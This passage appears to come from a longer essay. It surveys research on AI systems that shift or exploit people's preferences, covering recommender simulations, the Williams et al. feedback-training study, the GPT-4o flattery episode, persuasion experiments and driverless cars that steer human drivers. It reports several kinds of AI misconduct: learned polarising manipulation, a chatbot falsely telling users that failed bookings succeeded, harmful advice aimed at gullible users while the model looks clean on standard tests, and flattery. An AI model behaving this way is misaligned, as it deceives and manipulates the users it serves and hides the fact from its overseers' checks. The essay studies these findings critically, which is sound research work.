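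The system used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained system 10,000 times on each kind of user. The system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify which side the user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use this polarising strategy on centrists, whose opinions it could not change. The same strategy appeared with kinds of user that were not included in its training.

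A much cruder system earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the time and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because their learner settled on tampering even though a less manipulative policy earned about as much reward. But the crude system also polarised people a little, because it showed them some opposing articles by chance. The comparison suggests that deliberate tampering gained little, even in a simulation designed to make it possible.

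### Incentives that designers don't see

One remedy is to make the system short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from what a user does later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is difficult. They call an existing incentive hidden if the training method does not respond to it, and they looked for changes in training that would make it respond.

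One test is a small version of making a user more predictable. A program has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for the current round is zero for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will stop varying in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round, but removes 1 from the error in the next round if the first number has a variance of 1.

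Ordinary training did not teach the learners to give the distorted forecast, because it corrected each forecast using only that round's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their own later rounds easier performed better, so the procedure copied them more often. In large populations, the learners often came to give the distorted forecast, though nobody had changed how the error was calculated.

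In a second test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more on the current move, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next. A program that ignores the future should therefore defect. A simple Q-learner that ignored the future still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because it tended to repeat its moves, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earned 0, and defection follow defection, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

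Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing people a topic always increases their interest in it, and people who like what they see visit more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were usually of a single type. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on a weak system could have missed it.

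They proposed moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Penalising changes in preference

A designer can estimate how a recommender system would change people and penalize the system for those changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose doing this before deployment. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to infer people's preferences from their choices and simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender.

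The next step is to choose a standard for which changes in people's preferences to worry about. The standard could be the preferences people started with or those they would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues call the changes that would occur with a random feed "natural" shifts. The system gets extra reward when what people choose would also have appealed to them under the preferences used as the standard.

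They tested this on simulated users whose choices were less random in some regions of the space of possible preferences than in others. A system could get more engagement by moving people to the regions where they were easier to predict, so the simulation contains the effect that Russell described. The results below assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change:

| System | Value by present preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after a random feed |
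|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary reinforcement learner got the most engagement, but by leading people to choose things that had negative value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted system shifted people in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, reinforcement learning did far better on the two other measures, partly because training directly rewarded those scores.

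Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement would be unlikely to accept it. The systems ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced perfect knowledge of the users with a learned model, which matters because no company has perfect knowledge of its users.

A random feed also probably doesn't reveal anyone's natural preferences, since it influences people too. A penalty on all unusual change would discourage a system from introducing someone to a subject they would come to love. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem for a system that is rewarded according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. If the user becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the system would go on recommending as if she hadn't.

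All three studies are simulations in which the researchers assumed from the start that recommendations change people. They show that common training methods can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but they don't measure how large it is in real people.

### What automated accounts find

Researchers can audit YouTube by creating automated accounts, having them watch chosen videos, and recording what the site recommends. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such audits. In one, researchers used 100,000 accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. In another study, some of the same researchers found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as an account followed them.

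In a third audit, researchers gave accounts the viewing histories of real people and then switched the accounts to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme part of the history. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study, said that people who followed the algorithm's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). If so, much of the demand for such videos comes from the viewers.

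Audits that use automated accounts can show what a recommender offers, but not how its recommendations affect people, because an automated account has no opinions to change.

### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on people in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each later one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Half the participants got balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue, while for the rest, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Sessions averaged about 23 minutes.

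The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Choosing at random from the recommendations would have shifted the share by about 12 points, so the change in recommendations is enough to explain the change in viewing.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and their experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the estimated effects were not significantly different from zero. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations shifted conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both in the conservative direction. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos, and some watched a sequence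 that became steadily more extreme, but this also had little effect on opinions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that one session of slanted recommendations radicalises people in large numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover months of exposure, small groups that may be more susceptible, or versions of YouTube's algorithm from before its 2019 changes. The researchers also chose the slant themselves, so unlike in the simulations, no system was learning which videos would change a particular viewer.

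### Reranking feeds on X

A longer experiment on a real platform did change how people felt. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four.

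The extension changed nothing for three days, then altered the treated groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 flagged posts a day, a 23% increase. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American public feeling. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people were reading their feeds, but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters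 of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

*Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising the size of the effect, because the experiment took place at a heated moment among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The expert suggested that earlier experiments had often found little because they changed which side's views people saw rather than how much hostility they saw. This experiment also measured participants' feelings after a week, whereas Liu's measured opinions on policy after a single session.

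The experiment shows that the order of a feed can steer people. It is weaker evidence that an engagement-driven system would learn to steer them in this direction, because the changes had no significant effect on engagement. People shown more flagged posts liked 5.46% of posts, against 4.48% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts in general got more engagement than other posts, so a system that favours engagement may still show more hostility as a side effect. That would not be tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the system would do the same if nobody's feelings changed.

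### Has anyone measured predictability?

None of these field studies measured whether recommenders make people more predictable, as Russell claims. They measured what people watched, thought and felt, and how much they used the site. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and no published experiment seems to have tested Russell's claim yet.

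A company's own accuracy figures would not show whether its recommender is steering people, because predictions can improve while the person stays the same. They improve as records grow longer and as the choices on offer narrow. Suppose someone picks at random from four videos. A guess that she will pick a liberal one is right 50% of the time if two of the videos are liberal and 75% of the time if three are, even though she is still picking at random.

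A fair test would randomly assign people to one of two recommenders for several months, one trained on long-term reward and the other on the next click. At the end, everyone would choose from the same randomly selected videos. Researchers would then train the same prediction method on an equal number of these choices from each group and compare how well it predicted the rest. If people from the long-term group were easier to predict, that would be evidence for the first part of Russell's claim. To support the rest, researchers would also have to show that the system chose its recommendations because they made people easier to predict.

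## What do current alignment methods assume about people?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. A recommender system treats a click as a sign of what someone wants, while chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies is better. People sometimes choose things they don't want, so both methods need a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. The usual models assume that a person's wants stay fixed, that the system does not change those wants, and that the person's mistakes follow a known pattern.

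### From choices to scores

In the most common model, a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

p(option) = exp(β × its value) / (the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality because Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the energies of molecules has the same form.

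Suppose three replies from a chatbot are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a reader, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so she picks the replies 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If she has to choose between only two replies, A and B, the rule becomes

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

If A has a value of 2 and B has a value of 1, she picks A 73% of the time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this pairwise version in 1952 to rank things from comparisons, so this part of alignment comes from statistics, not fire control.

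Developers use the pairwise rule in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters read pairs of replies and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate the system's behaviour. The model gives each reply a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

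Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1, and so predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick A. If the rater picks A, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater picks B, training narrows it in proportion to 0.73. This correction has the Widrow-Hoff form, a small step proportional to the outcome minus the prediction. On average, the gap stays at 1 if raters pick A 73% of the time.

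The reward model treats disagreement among raters as a sign that two replies are close in value. But if 73 raters in 100 would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B, the data would look the same as if every rater picked A 73% of the time, and the scores would describe an average that matches no actual rater.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Raters know they are being asked for their opinion, but researchers have also tried to infer what people want from what they do. Control theorists worked on a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. Engineers normally choose an objective, such as minimising squared error plus a penalty for effort, and calculate the control rule that best meets it. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman started from the rule instead and asked which objectives, if any, it would be optimal for.

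A gunner makes a simple example. Suppose he controls how fast his gun turns, and he turns it at two degrees per second for every degree of error. If the cost is

q × (error)² + r × (turning speed)²

added up over time, the best rule is to turn at √(q/r) times the error. The gunner's rule is therefore optimal if q is four times r, so he behaves as if squared error mattered four times as much to him as squared turning speed. His behaviour reveals only the ratio, since q = 4 and r = 1 predict the same movements as q = 400 and r = 100.

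Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the equivalent problem for Markov decision processes in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for rewards that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given the rewards. The mathematics is close to Kalman's, though that alone doesn't show that one led to the other. Far too many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the early methods chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

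People also make mistakes, which a method that assumes perfect behaviour can't interpret well. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues addressed this by applying the exponential rule to whole sequences of actions. Under this rule, a driver is most likely to take the best route, fairly likely to take one nearly as good, and very unlikely to take a terrible one. This approach largely replaced the earlier one.

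The rule works well if mistakes are random, but many are not. Suppose a woman wants to give up smoking, and a day without cigarettes is worth 1 more to her than a day with them. With β at 1, the rule gives a 27% chance that she smokes on any one day. The chance that she smokes ten days in a row is about two in a million, so a program that sees her do so will conclude that she prefers smoking. By the same reasoning, a program can conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

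### Why more data doesn't settle it

Perhaps a program could learn the pattern of a person's mistakes along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same ones. Here are four accounts of the weak chess player:

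| What the player wants | How the player plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever the goal |
| To avoid every move he makes | By always doing the opposite of what he wants |

All four accounts of the player predict every move equally well. Any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the player in more games won't help us choose between them, because each account can cover those games too. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

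Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The last three accounts in the table contain little else, so they are about as short as an account can be. The sensible account is longer because it also has to specify which of the player's moves are mistakes. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so "wants to win and plays badly" is about as simple as "wants to lose and plans in the opposite way."

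This part of the argument is not a full proof, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not happen in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

People learn about each other's goals all the time, so the result implies that they rely on more than observation. When a friend says she wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette, we usually take her words as better evidence of her goal than her action. Speaking is behaviour too, so trusting her words over her action requires an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions. Powers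 also relied on more than observation when he worked out which cursor a person was controlling, because he had asked them to hold one steady.

### Which assumptions are old?

Several assumptions behind these methods resemble ones that engineers made during the war.

| Assumption about the person | Closest wartime counterpart |
|---|---|
| Preferences stay fixed | Wiener's assumption that flight is stationary |
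| Mistakes follow a known random pattern | The remnant that a linear rule left unexplained in a gun layer's response |
| The system does not change the person | A pilot who has not noticed the guns |
| Choices reveal a hidden goal | None |

These resemblances are not good evidence that alignment methods came from control theory, because anyone who learns from past data has to assume that something stays the same, whether they are studying pilots, voters or the weather.

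The second row also leaves out an important new feature of alignment research, the search for a hidden goal. Engineers could measure a gun layer's errors because they had told him what to aim at. Alignment researchers don't know the goal, so they have to assume a pattern of errors to find it.

The assumption that the system does not change the person is old, but it has become riskier. A chatbot is trained to earn people's approval and, unlike Wiener's predictor, it talks to those people. If its replies can change what they approve of, they may become what control theory calls the plant, the thing being controlled.

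### Bob and the conspiracy videos

To study this possibility, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added the person's state of mind to the Markov decision process. (Carroll also led the 2022 work on penalising recommenders for changing preferences.) The state of mind, θ, covers everything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The reward depends on θ, and so does what happens next:

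p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process includes the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state of mind θ, leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. Its mathematics doesn't determine which version of the person should judge the system.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so he rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100.

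Suppose the system tries to maximize the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time objective. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and over ten steps the scores are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his initial wishes. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple models in which a person has two states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the person can be kept more satisfied on average in the second state than in the first, a system with this objective will always change the person once it plans far enough ahead.

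Bob's later happiness would show that the system was right only if 100 points from the later Bob mean as much as 100 points from the earlier one, and if points from different times can simply be added. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Judging the system by that happiness also leaves out the fact that the later Bob exists only because the system overrode the earlier one.

The obvious alternative is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the system won't push him toward them. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changes his mind for reasons of his own, the system will try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

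This objective doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

### Eight answers, none of them safe

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives:

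| Who judges the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | It can't help them to do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
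| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | The system can still use tricks that work at once |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must prefer the system to no system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

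All eight either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be of much use. The last is the most careful, and it can sometimes permit helpful influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would all agree that staying stuck is worse, so a system could encourage either career. Bob's two selves agree on nothing, so the system would have to leave him alone.

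The strongest argument against there being one correct formula is the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she feels energetic and is glad it did. Carroll and colleagues gave her exactly the same numbers as Bob. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

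A defender of such formulas could say that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether the system misled the person. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt anyone could collect one in practice. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

Planning less far ahead helps with Bob, since a system that plans only two steps ahead leaves him alone. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only later do people lose trust in the site and click less. A system has to plan further ahead to account for that later drop.

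### Training on thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make replies like the popular ones more likely, and repeated the process several times.

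Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they were tempted to take drugs and rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also sometimes tried to talk them out of the trip.

In the experiments about drugs and similar temptations, Williams and colleagues made only some users reward bad advice. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result also held without that hint. In the 2% case, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery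 and toxic language.

These results mix two kinds of behaviour. A chatbot that tells a drug user what he wants to hear is exploiting a preference he already has, and it can score well without changing him. The influence incentive is clearer in another set of conversations, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good short-term experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to get more users to try it by playing down the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

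They also tried to prevent the harm by mixing in ordinary safety training, but this had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making one.

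No real person gave feedback in these experiments, and the researchers decided in advance which bad behaviour users would reward. A milder problem appeared with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it. In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

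The episode shows that OpenAI had used feedback from users as a reward, and that users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model was serving them well. It doesn't prove that this feedback caused the flattery, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

### Raters are not users

In standard RLHF, the people who judge the replies are usually not the people who will use the chatbot. Williams and colleagues accept that this difference matters. A chatbot normally knows nothing about its rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general, not how to pick out the 2% who are easily fooled. If it later persuades a user of something, the user's new opinion doesn't affect a reward model that has already been trained.

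Training episodes are also short. Standard RLHF rewards a single reply, so a plan that annoys Bob today and pleases him next week gets no reward. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and didn't make the chatbot noticeably more harmful than training over one or two steps did. They expect this protection to weaken as methods for training over longer conversations improve.

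This argument is a good answer to the fear that ordinary RLHF teaches chatbots to reshape people over months. It is a weaker answer to the fear of flattery and false confidence, which work on almost everyone and can do so in a single reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that a rater judges a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed her. Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF made models better at convincing real raters that wrong answers were right. The argument also holds only while companies keep users' reactions out of training, and the GPT-4o update shows that they don't always.

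### How far can a chatbot move someone?

An incentive to change people matters only if the system can change them. Several experiments in 2026 measured this ability by instructing chatbots to persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

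Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a conversation on a non-political topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after being coached with it.

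When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides, and there is little sign that it depends on detailed knowledge of the person. A system can apparently change people's opinions without a good model of them as individuals.

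Compared with a control conversation, AI also raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also found no lasting difference in people's willingness to donate.

People in these studies had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search and the other usual features, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the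 user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
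| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The change on the full attitude scale was barely statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test.

The covert assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity explains only part of the gap, because Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument, and the covert assistant wrote only about 54 words about basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 from the open persuader.

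Timing probably made the gap look larger too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who'd had an opening for an argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually receiving the arguments was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people may have differed from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hackenburg's follow-up also suggests that much of the 21 points would fade.

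Even though the persuasion was restrained, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that rewarded its chatbot for keeping users would therefore have some reason to train out such persuasion.

The experiment is reassuring about a company that secretly adds a political instruction to an otherwise ordinary assistant, but it is less informative about influence that a system learns for itself. The researchers fixed the message in advance, on a subject that seldom comes up, and the assistant's training did not reward it for finding out what worked on each user. A chatbot trained on approval would gain from changing the user's opinion of its replies, and it would have an opportunity to do so in every conversation.

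## Can an AI system model people without treating them as something to steer?

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments tried to change people's minds because researchers had told them to. A machine may also steer people to get its own job done. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a driverless car a model of how a human driver would respond to its movements. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres, which emerged from the car's planning. A user study suggested that they worked on real people.

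The car's software first uses data from people in a driving simulator to learn what drivers want. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes these preferences as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. The software then works out the driver's best response to each move the car might make, and chooses the move that leaves the car best off after that response.

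Suppose that merging ahead of a driver is worth 5 to the car if she brakes and −100 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 2. If the car's model predicts that she will hold her speed, the car waits. If the model predicts a 99% chance that she will brake, the car merges, because merging is then worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 on average. If she is looking at her phone and the chance falls to 90%, merging is worth −5.5 and the car waits. Sadigh reports that the planner did avoid the merge when it detected that the driver was distracted.

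Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call this arrangement an "underactuated dynamical system," the control engineer's term for a system with fewer controls than independent ways of moving. In Barto, Sutton and Anderson's simulation, for example, the program could push only the cart and had to move the pole through it. The driverless car's software likewise controls one car and moves the other through its driver's reactions. When the software merges in order to make that driver brake, she is its plant in the strict sense, the system it is controlling.

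Robots had used a similar model to limit how much they disrupted people. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that learns from people's past behaviour what they tend to avoid, and uses this to forecast where a pedestrian will walk. A robot can then balance its travel time against the disruption it would cause the pedestrian. The method uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is also one of the techniques Sadigh lists for learning what drivers want.

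So the two systems differ in their forecasts and objectives, not in how they represent a person's goals. The robot's forecast of where someone will walk if left alone has no term for the robot's actions, so the robot can't search it for a way to make her step aside. The robot's objective also penalizes disrupting her, whereas the car's objective includes a driver's braking only as far as it affects the car. A designer can change the forecast or the objective without changing the other.

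### What a pure forecast costs

If a robot's model of people leaves out how they respond to its actions, the robot can't plan to manipulate them, but it can also become unable to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a robot that doesn't allow for this may calculate that every path ahead is blocked, and stop. Sadigh makes a similar complaint about driverless cars, arguing that people are "not simply a disturbance to be avoided."

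A robot without a model of how people respond to it still affects them, but it can't predict how. A self-driving car programmed to treat other drivers' speeds as constant can't calculate how hard a driver will have to brake if it pulls out in front of them. Helping people also depends on knowing how they respond. A tutoring program, for example, needs estimates of how a pupil does with and without hints to determine whether the hints help.

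Influence can also benefit the people it affects. In Sadigh's traffic simulations, the average delay was four times as long in the worst outcome with selfish route choices as in the best outcome with driverless cars that would take longer routes. One proposal is to price driverless rides so that some passengers choose the slower roads. A passenger can see the price and refuse it, but a driver has little choice but to brake when a car cuts in front of her. Her lack of choice seems a better reason to object to the merge than the car's prediction of her reaction.

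### Charging the car for the inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, acknowledged that cars that plan through people's responses had begun to cut people off and to inch into junctions to go first. (Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, co-wrote both this paper and Sadigh's original one.) They kept the model of the driver's response and changed what the car minimises:

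car's own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in an alternative world)

The number λ sets how much weight the car gives to the driver's inconvenience. If merging now gains the car 3 points and loses the driver 2, the car merges when λ is 1 and waits when λ is 2. In the simulations, a car with a higher λ left a larger gap when it merged, and sometimes pulled in behind the driver instead. The car gets no bonus for making her better off than in the alternative world, so it has no incentive to seek out people to help.

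Somebody has to choose that alternative world. Sun and colleagues tried three in a simulation where a human driver wants to turn right in front of a driverless car that is going straight on:

| Alternative world | What the driver could do there | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| The driverless car isn't there | Turn at once | Slows down and lets her go |
| The driverless car exists only to help her | Turn at once | Slows down and lets her go |
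| The driverless car keeps its present speed | Slow down and wait | Goes first |

In the last case the car can go first and still count as perfectly courteous, because she would have had to wait anyway. Carroll and colleagues faced the same choice of baseline when they penalised recommenders for shifting people's preferences. Roads at least have right-of-way rules that could help settle that choice. The simulations also gave the car the driver's true costs, which a real car would have to estimate. Still, when Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term to a model of human drivers, its predictions came significantly closer to recorded traffic, so people seem to show some courtesy of this kind themselves.

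### Giving the machine no goal of its own

The courteous car's goals still compete with the driver's. In 2016, Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell had described a theoretical model without that conflict, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a range of possible goals and narrows it by watching what the person does, so she has a reason to act in ways that make her goal clear.

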